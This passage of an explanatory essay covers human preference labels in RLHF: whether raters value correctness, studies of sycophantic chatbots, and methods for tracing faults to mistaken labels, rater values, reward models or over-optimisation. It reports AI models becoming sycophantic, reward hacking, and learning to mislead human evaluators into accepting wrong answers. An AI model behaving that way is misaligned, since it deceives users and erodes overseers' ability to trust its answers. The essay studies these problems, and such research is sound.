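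| Maximum given in A | Tablets over the limit (s) | Penalty (2 × s) | A's remaining lead (5 − 2s) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 5 | A |
| 9 | 1 | 2 | 3 | A |
| 10 | 2 | 4 | 1 | A |
| 12 | 4 | 8 | −3 | B |
| 16 | 8 | 16 | −11 | B |

The rater switches somewhere between two and four extra tablets, so w lies between 5/4 and 5/2, or 1.25 and 2.5 points per tablet. A version with 11 tablets would also lose to B, which would narrow the range to between 1.67 and 2.5.

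Estimating w requires both the flipping point and a, the number of points by which the rater scores the correct version of A above B. If another rater switched at the same point but had an a of only one, that rater's w would be between 0.25 and 0.5, a fifth as large as the first rater's, because a much smaller penalty would cancel A's advantage.

Points on a scale also mean different things to different people. For a group of raters, researchers can instead estimate scores from choices, using the Bradley-Terry model. If 88 percent of raters prefer the correct version of A, its lead in score is about 2. If the raters split evenly once A is two tablets over the limit, the error has cancelled that lead, and w is about 1 per tablet. This is an average, so some raters may switch at the first extra tablet and others may never switch.

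The penalty may also rise unevenly with severity. One extra tablet may do nothing while eight may damage the liver, so a sensible rater's penalty would climb steeply in between. Researchers then learn from the flipping point only that the penalty at that severity is about as large as a. They can measure the penalty at other severities by rewriting B in better or worse prose, which changes a and moves the flipping point. They should also include an absurd version with 80 tablets, because anyone who keeps A at that dose probably hasn't read the note or doesn't believe it.

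### How much correctness counts in ordinary ratings

Most of the evidence is less direct, because it comes from studies of which errors and features go with low or high ratings. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of online workers check 900 texts, mostly from language models that are now long out of date, for ten types of error. A different group scored the overall quality of the same texts from 1 to 5. The researchers used a regression to estimate how much each type of error lowered the score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most, while factual errors lowered it by much less.

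The low weight on factual errors in that regression is a poor estimate of w. The regression can't separate raters who didn't mind an error from raters who never noticed it. In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues told the models to write either assertively or cautiously, and checked 300 examples for each error type themselves. The workers had found too few factual errors, especially in assertive text. Assertive answers also tended to get higher quality scores (a correlation of 0.68). The workers agreed less about factual errors than about refusals, and inconsistent marking usually makes a regression understate an effect. They also marked each error only as present or absent, so a wrong date counted as much as a dangerous instruction.

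More recent work has similar limits. For *Search Arena* (2025), a collection of votes on chatbots that search the web, three experts judged 100 of the same comparisons and agreed with the users 68 percent of the time, excluding ties, compared with 50 percent expected from guessing. The researchers say they don't treat the preferred answer as the correct one. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) found that bold text and varied vocabulary were most reliably associated with winning on a French voting site, although better answers may also use more bold text.

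People say that correctness matters to them. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed the 1,396 people in the PRISM dataset who rated the importance of seven qualities and then scored chatbot replies. Factuality's importance averaged 88.7 out of 100, just behind helpfulness at 89.6. But length, formatting and refusal language, which the survey had not asked about, were at least as closely related to the reply scores as the textual features chosen to represent the seven qualities.

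The participants may still have been right about themselves. Chen and colleagues did not check whether the replies were true, and a count of textual features is a crude substitute for factuality. When they instead used other participants' impressions of each model, people who gave a quality higher priority did favour models thought to have it. Raters may sincerely reward replies that look factual even when those replies contain errors.

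Raters may also have few chances to choose based on correctness. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) reports a check of 50 cases from real conversations, in which only 12 responses contained factual claims. Nine of the 12 had at least one error. In two instances the user picked the option with the most mistakes, but the check can't show whether those users knew about the mistakes.

In commercial labelling, raters may give weight to correctness because their instructions require it. Under the guidelines in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), raters mark one response "much better" when it is correct and the other isn't, and use "slightly better" for minor differences in clarity and formatting. A rater who follows these guidelines will switch to B once A's figure counts as incorrect, however charming A is. Such labels are useful for training an accurate model, but they measure how closely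 raters follow the guidelines. Researchers studying raters' own values need to ask them which response they themselves prefer.

### People who knew that one answer was false

Bar-Or Nirman, Weizman and Azaria (2024), in *Fool Me, Fool Me*, came closest to observing people knowingly trade accuracy for other qualities. They showed 71 people in the United States pairs of ChatGPT answers about events too recent for the model to know about. In each pair, one answer admitted that the model didn't know, and the other gave false information. The instructions explained this difference before anyone chose. Participants still preferred the false answer in 247 of 355 choices, or 70 percent. Even counting each person's five choices as one, the margin of error is about 11 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the majority.

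Misunderstanding explains little of this. In another version, 80 people made the same kind of choice and then judged whether a sentence from their chosen answer was true or false. They preferred the false answer 68 percent of the time, and 85 percent of those who did so judged the sentence correctly. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time, so 85 percent is what we would expect if 70 percent knew the sentence was false and the rest guessed.

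This result is still weak evidence that people put little weight on truth. Participants chose between a false answer and one with no information, whereas the painkiller rater can get the correct figure by choosing B. The events also did not affect participants' lives, so the error may have seemed almost harmless. In their feedback, participants rated accuracy as more important than confidence and said they trusted ChatGPT more when it admitted not knowing something. Bar-Or Nirman and colleagues did not show participants that this feedback conflicted with their choices, or let them choose again.

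Raters' choices may depend on the stakes. In two further experiments, participants chose between an ordinary answer and a version of the same answer with the false statements crossed out in grey. They chose the ordinary version 60 percent of the time when they only had to pick, and 51 percent when they also had to judge a sentence from the version they picked. Each experiment had about 75 participants, so the drop could be due to chance. Some participants said the unmarked text looked neater.

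### Chatbots that agree with their users

An AI system is called sycophantic if it flatters users or agrees with them when it shouldn't. If people like such systems, they might value the flattery even when they know about it, or they might like the systems only because they haven't noticed it.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people in total. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either took their side or didn't. Those whose chatbot took their side rated its answers 9 percent higher in quality and were 13 percent more inclined to use it again. They were also more convinced that they had been right, and 10 percent less willing to apologise or make amends.

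The comparison exaggerates the appeal of flattery, because the researchers had instructed the other chatbot to treat the user's behaviour as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. People who prefer a flatterer to an accuser may still like a fair-minded adviser best. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people talk briefly about a personal situation with three unlabelled chatbots, one agreeable, one neutral and one challenging, and then choose one to continue with. Participants chose the agreeable one 54.6 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected by chance. Those who chose it were more likely than the others to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice.

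Feeling understood is a real benefit, so the participants seem more likely to have preferred that quality than to have failed to notice bad advice. But they did not know which chatbot was designed to agree with them, and some might have felt less understood if they had.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared approval with accuracy. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini different instructions and tested each version on questions that invite common misconceptions while a simulated user kept pushing a wrong answer. Separately, 200 people each discussed policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one version and rated it from 1 to 5.

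| Version | Correct answers under pressure | Average rating for respect or satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Told to put accuracy first | 81.9% | Respect 3.66, satisfaction 3.76 |
| No special instructions | 59.6% | Satisfaction 4.41 |
| Told to put agreement first | 8.7% | Respect 4.47 |

The accurate version did worse than the others on both ratings. But its accuracy was measured on one task and its ratings on another, which mostly had no correct answer to defend. Naveed and Fain say this doesn't mean participants knowingly preferred incorrect answers.

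None of these three studies told participants about errors and then asked them again. Cheng and colleagues explained the manipulation only after collecting the ratings, but they suggested that preferences might shift once people could see the sycophancy. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) later tested a version of that idea in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, in which 2,610 people discussed a personal conflict with an agreeable chatbot. Some of them saw a banner above the chat warning that the chatbot might take their side even when they were wrong.

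The warning lowered people's wish to return by 0.15 standard deviations, which is small. It didn't detectably change how understood they felt or how sure they were of being in the right, so part of the chatbot's appeal remained after a general warning. Such a warning is much weaker than a reveal, however, because people can accept that a chatbot flatters its users and still assume it was right about them. Participants also gave only one rating, and nobody showed them a specific fault in the advice, such as a fact about the other person's position that the chatbot had ignored.

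### Whether to train on a choice made with full knowledge

Suppose a rater still wants A, and the follow-up questions show that the rater believes the correction and isn't just sticking to the first choice. People disagree about whether a developer should then train on the label.

One side argues that showing raters the truth is all the correction that is legitimate, and that discarding the label afterward would replace the rater's values with the developer's. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) similarly proposes that AI systems should not worsen factual errors that shape people's preferences, and may help to reduce them, but it excludes moral disagreement.

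Defenders of informed choice can also point to people who say that agreeable AI helps them. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found that about 10 percent of the online discussions it examined were positive about ChatGPT's sycophancy or related behaviour, and roughly as many showed serious concern. One user defended flattery that someone going through a divorce had found helpful. Outsiders need a reason other than finding this preference undignified to call it a defect.

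The other side answers that people can know about an error and still not know how living with such errors will affect them. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues assigned people a chatbot to discuss personal matters with for three weeks. Those given the agreeable chatbot ended up less satisfied with their real social interactions than those given the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). The difference is small and comes from an exploratory measure, but few users would have predicted it when choosing a chatbot.

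Batista and Griffiths (2026) show in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* how the harm from sycophancy can go unnoticed. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to work out the rule behind them, which was that all three were even. Someone who guesses "rising by two" and receives 8, 10, 12 as the next example becomes more confident without getting closer to the rule. When an ordinary chatbot supplied the examples, 5.9 percent of participants found the rule, compared with 29.5 percent when the examples were random even numbers. The chatbot's users also grew more confident, so they had little reason to suspect that anything was wrong.

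This disagreement is partly about evidence. Researchers could tell raters about the later effects as well as the error, then ask for their preference again. Some would switch, and those who didn't would have a better claim to have made an informed choice.

Giving raters more information can't settle whether their choices harm others. The person who never receives an apology has no say in how the user rates the chatbot. The painkiller rater is also choosing for a stranger, who has not agreed to trade safety for pleasant prose. Even a user who chooses only for themselves affects other people if the developer trains a shared model on the choice. Respect for informed choice is therefore a good argument for letting users adjust their own chatbot, within limits, but a much weaker one for training everyone's chatbot on what some raters will tolerate. A developer can record the kept choice as evidence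 of the rater's values and still decline to reward the answer containing the overdose.

For the painkiller answers, the developer can mostly avoid the conflict by adding a third answer with A's prose and B's figure, which should satisfy raters who care about either. It is less clear that this would work for agreeable chatbots, because Naveed and Fain could not tell whether people disliked the way the accurate version disagreed or the disagreement itself. More tactful wording would solve the first problem, but if people object to any disagreement, a developer can't both answer honestly and get their full approval.

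## Tracing a model's fault to mistaken labels, raters' values or the reward model

Developers often find a fault in a finished model, such as confident false answers, and want to know where it came from. If raters overlooked the false claims, the developer can show them the truth before collecting labels, as in the hindsight training described earlier. If raters recognized the false claims and preferred the confident answers anyway, more fact-checking won't change their labels. If raters mostly chose the accurate answers, the problem arose later, in the reward model or in the training that used its scores.

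### The procedure

1. Define the fault precisely enough for two people to agree on it, for example "a false factual claim stated without any doubt". Measure how often the model shows it before and after training on preferences. If the rate has not risen, the labels are probably not the cause, and the model may simply not know the facts.
2. Search the preference data for pairs in which exactly one answer has the fault, and count how many labels favour that answer.
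3. Score the same pairs with the reward model, and count how often the faulty answer gets the higher score.
4. Reveal the truth to the raters whose labels favoured the fault, with placebo notes and a check that they understood. Calculate the share of mistakes from the reversal rate.
5. Correct or remove the suspect labels, retrain, and measure the fault again.

If the original raters have left, new raters from the same workforce can judge the pairs and then be told the truth. How often they change their preference shows how often such raters make the mistake, but not which of the old labels are wrong.

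OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a search much like the third step. Its models had begun to mention goblins and gremlins more and more often in their metaphors. The company compared answers containing these words with answers to the same tasks without them, and found that one reward, designed to encourage a "Nerdy" personality, favoured the answers with creatures in 76.2 percent of the datasets it checked. OpenAI traced the fault to this reward but doesn't say whether people's labels lay behind it, so we don't know how the fault got there.

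Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, found that OLMo 2, an open model, sometimes complied with harmful requests it would normally refuse if the user added a harmless formatting instruction. They ranked the 378,341 training pairs by how closely each matched the accompanying change in the model's internal activity. Removing 30,000 high-ranking pairs and retraining reduced the fault by about 63 percent, and switching their labels instead reduced it by 78 percent. This is good evidence that those labels helped cause the fault. But GPT-4o had supplied the labels, so there were no raters to ask whether they stood by them.

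### When a higher score means a worse answer

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimisation as the stage of training at which raising the reward model's score lowers the true quality of the answers. Gao, Schulman and Hilton demonstrated this in 2023 with experiments in which the score kept rising while quality peaked and then fell. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cautions that they measured quality with another reward model, which stood in for people.

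A small example shows how this can happen. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) imagines a model with three possible answers to a prompt. It gives two ordinary answers 49 percent of the time each, and a third answer 2 percent of the time. Their true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but the third answer exploits a flaw in the reward model and gets the highest score. Suppose the scores are 1, 0 and 2. In the idealised training that Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*,

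new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(β × score),

where β measures how hard the training pushes towards high scores. The three answers then give these results:

| β | Share of the third answer | Average score | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 2% | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 8% | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 21% | 1.12 | 0.77 |
| 4 | 69% | 1.68 | 0.56 |

Gentle training helps because it moves the model from the middling answer to the good one. Stronger training makes the worst answer the most common. This can happen even if no rater made a mistake, because the preference data may not have included any answers like the worst one.

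Such a decline comes from reward-model errors that favour particular kinds of answer. A reward model that adds the same number of points to every answer still ranks them correctly, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out.

Developers can look for over-optimisation by saving copies of the model during training and checking each copy's answers against the ground truth. If the fault becomes rarer and then more common while the reward model's score keeps rising, over-optimisation is the likely cause. Developers can also retrain the reward model on labels for the newer answers. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), this slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less than the one before.

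### Working through some invented counts

Suppose four chatbots give confident false answers about medicines. For each chatbot, the developer finds 1,000 training pairs that contain one confident false answer and one accurate answer.

| Labels for the false answer | Reversed after the reveal | Pairs where the reward model scores the false answer higher | Likely source of the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
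| 640 | 416 | 650 | Mistaken labels |
| 640 | 96 | 630 | Raters' values |
| 210 | Not needed | 580 | Reward model |
| 210 | Not needed | 220 | Over-optimisation |

Raters reversed 416 of the 640 labels, or 65 percent. If they reverse 10 percent of sound labels and 80 percent of mistaken ones, the formula from earlier gives a mistake share of 0.55/0.70, or 79 percent, which is about 503 labels. Correcting those would leave only 137 labels in favour of the false answers.

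With 96 reversals, the same calculation gives about 46 mistakes, and 594 labels would still favour the false answers. If those raters understood and believed the correction, they seem to care more about something other than truth, perhaps the confident tone. But we can't infer much about their values from the low count if many of them didn't believe the correction.

Mistakes can give false answers their lead even when most of the labels favoring them are not mistaken. Correcting 140 of the 640 labels, or about 22 percent, would leave the two kinds of answer level at 500 each. The developer should therefore ask whether correcting the mistakes would remove the lead, not just whether most of the labels are mistaken.

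When only 210 labels favour the false answers but the reward model scores them higher in 580 pairs, it has failed to learn these raters' judgements. It may have learned to favour confident answers from other pairs, where they usually won and were often right. If the reward model mostly matches the raters' labels but the finished chatbot gives more false answers than before training, the developer should test the reward model on the chatbot's new answers, which may differ from anything in the 1,000 pairs.

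The causes can also combine. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) trained models on comparisons that were either always correct or made by a small, error-prone model. With correct comparisons, the model improved even when the penalty for moving away from its starting point was weak. With unreliable comparisons, a weak penalty led to over-optimisation, and a strong one kept the model from improving much. A fault that appears late in training may therefore have begun with mistaken labels.

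### Why the share of mistakes isn't the share of faulty answers

If 20 percent of the labels are mistakes, it doesn't follow that 20 percent of the model's answers will be faulty. Suppose raters choose the false answer in 55 percent of pairs, so that the reward model scores it log(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20, higher than the accurate one. Suppose also that the model gave false answers 10 percent of the time before training. The formula with β then gives:

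| β | False answers if 55% of labels favour them | False answers if 45% of labels favour them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 23% | 4% |
| 10 | 45% | 1.5% |
| 20 | 86% | 0.2% |

At a β of 10, changing ten labels in every hundred reduces false answers from 45 percent to 1.5 percent. Even a small share of mistaken labels can do great harm if it causes false answers to be preferred more often than accurate ones, and a larger share can do little harm if it doesn't.

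The table assumes that all false answers get the same score. Shapira and colleagues show that real scores can vary, so false answers may score lower on average and still become more common under strong training if a few of them get extremely high scores. If the model almost never gives a false answer to some question before training, moderate training on biased scores will do little to make false answers to it more common.

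### Swapping labels on purpose

Wu tested how much wrong labels damage a reward model. He swapped the preferred and rejected answers in a random share of the Anthropic-HH pairs, trained reward models on the result, and tested them on pairs he hadn't altered. One measure was the reward margin, which is how much higher the model scores the preferred answer on average. Swapping 16.3 percent of the labels halved the margin for a model with 86 million parameters, and swapping 32.6 percent halved it for one with 2 billion.

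Accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the preferred answer got the higher score, changed much less. These are the results for the smaller model:

| Labels swapped | Fall in accuracy | Test pairs ranked differently from the model trained on unaltered labels |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points | 11% |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 20% |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 44% |

A developer who tracked only accuracy would probably not notice the 10 percent of swapped labels. Accuracy can also mislead when the errors are real, because the same raters usually label the test set. If they all tend to miss wrong doses, a reward model that favours wrong doses will score well on the test.

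Wu also used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers. With half the labels swapped, the picks were no better than random, according to the reward model trained on unaltered labels. Yet the damaged model's own scores for its picks kept rising as it chose from more answers, so a developer who looked only at those scores would have thought the selection was working.

Which labels were swapped also mattered. When Wu swapped the labels on the 30 percent of pairs with the smallest margins, the smaller model ranked 40 percent of the test pairs differently. Swapping the 30 percent with the largest margins changed the ranking of only 23 percent. This is surprising, since swapping a clear pair seems like the worse error. Wu's explanation is that close pairs contribute most to what a reward model learns. If that holds for larger models, it is a problem, because raters are also most likely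 to waver on close pairs.

These percentages are not safe limits for real mistakes. The dataset already contained errors, which Wu puts at 10 to 15 percent, before any labels were swapped. More importantly, random swaps take votes from both answers, whereas real mistakes tend to favour the persuasive one. Suppose 80 of 100 raters would choose the accurate answer if they knew the facts. Swapping 32 percent of the labels at random still leaves that answer ahead, with about 61 votes. But if 32 of those 80 raters miss the error and choose the false answer, the accurate answer loses with 48 votes. Both cases have the same share of wrong labels, but only the one-sided mistakes teach the reward model to prefer the false answer.

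### Evaluators who accepted more wrong answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, found a fault that looks like an ideal case for this procedure. They trained two models, both now old, one to answer questions about long stories and the other to write programs. People then had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers or programs that people accepted as correct.

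| Task | Before RLHF | After RLHF | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, with a reward model trained for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% | 24.1 points |
| Reading, with a general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% | 23.5 points |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | 18.3 points |

The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points in one task and 18.3 in the other, though the paper's summary writes these increases as percentages. In relative terms, both are increases of about 60 percent. The models did not become noticeably more accurate. On the reading task with the general reward model, people's approval rose by 9.4 percentage points while correctness fell by 1.8.

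The people in the table judged the finished models, and their judgments played no part in the training, so the models can't have learned to write persuasive answers from these people's mistakes. The training for the programs used no human labels, so there was no rater to show the truth to. Instead, Wen and colleagues gave a program full reward if it passed the two easiest tests, to imitate the few simple tests that people usually write. A program could earn that reward and still fail the harder tests.

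The reading results had a different problem. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2025), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward models were given only the question, the two possible answers and the model's argument, without the story. They could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the text. The model being trained was given only the beginning of each story, which was too little to determine the correct answer in about 86 to 88 percent of cases, according to a check with GPT-4o.

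Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model. They used a newer language model, gave both models the full stories, and made some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent, and the reward model's score rose with it. When they kept the newer language model but removed most of the text again, accuracy stayed near chance. But it no longer fell as the score rose, so the missing text can't explain all of the original result. They did not repeat the study with human evaluators or retrain the programming model, although they found that the code had also cut off about a third of the programming prompts.

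Wen and colleagues replied that the limits were deliberate. They argued that raters with only a few minutes can't check a long text either, and that many developers shorten texts to save computing power. This is a fair defence of studying a reward model with too little information, but a weaker one of presenting the result as what ordinary RLHF does, especially since, as Chandna and colleagues note, the paper doesn't mention the missing text. Even a hurried rater could consult the story, and the model being trained could not learn to answer correctly without it.

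Given this criticism, a developer should first give the reward model everything the raters saw and score the pairs again, before asking raters about their labels. If the model now scores the correct answers higher, the labels were good enough and the fault lay in information missing from the model's input. For the reading task, the repeated training suggests this is what happened.

Whatever the cause, the evaluators were still misled. After the model was trained, they accepted about two thirds of its wrong answers to the reading questions. If a developer used such judgments as labels for the next round of training, many of the labels would probably be rater mistakes. The developer could find out how many by showing the raters the truth.

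### Agreement that the user deserved

Many people blame raters for sycophancy because they think raters reward chatbots for agreeing with them. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, checked this theory in three sets of human labels. They used an AI judge to rate how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. To test the judge, three of the researchers labelled 299 answers themselves, and the judge matched their majority verdict 92 percent of the time.

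The table shows how much more often the preferred answer was the more agreeable of the two than the less agreeable one.

| | Anthropic-HH | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 points | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested factual claims | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

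The overall preference for agreement is weak, and much of it comes from cases where the user was right. A rater who prefers agreement with a true claim has made no mistake, so a developer who counted every preference for agreement as sycophancy would blame some raters for good judgment. The votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing chatbots, are an exception, because raters there strongly favoured agreement with invalid moral claims, such as a user's poor excuse for treating a friend badly. Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't show raters the problem and ask again, so we don't know whether the raters had overlooked it or wanted the support. Showing raters the truth would also be harder here than for a dose, since there may be no fact to show them.

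Correct labels can still contribute to sycophancy. If users are usually right in the training data, a reward model can learn to reward agreement in general, including agreement with false claims. Relabeling would not help, because the labels are already correct. The developer would need more pairs in which the user is wrong and raters prefer the answer that corrects the user.

Some sycophancy also comes from how people use the finished model. Across 14 models, placing a matching profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points, so the developer should measure sycophancy with and without such a profile before searching the labels for mistakes.

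Sometimes a model learns a fault from training pairs that don't openly show it. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) examines a stage of training after which OLMo 3, an open model, gave up correct answers under pressure from the user 32 percent of the time, up from 12 percent. None of the training pairs examined openly showed this behaviour. In many of them, a large model had written all the preferred answers and a small one all the rejected answers, and the large model was far more likely to give in to users. Training on just those pairs produced a rate of 35 percent, and training on them with all the labels switched produced a rate of 0.6 percent.

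The labels clearly caused the fault, but no single label was a mistake that a rater could take back. Each preferred answer looked harmless and was usually better than the rejected one. Blank and colleagues removed up to 60,000 of the most suspect pairs, with little effect. Models wrote and selected these pairs, but people would probably have made similar choices and stuck with them after being shown the truth. A developer who found few reversals might then conclude that raters value sycophancy, when the cause was the choice of which models wrote the answers.
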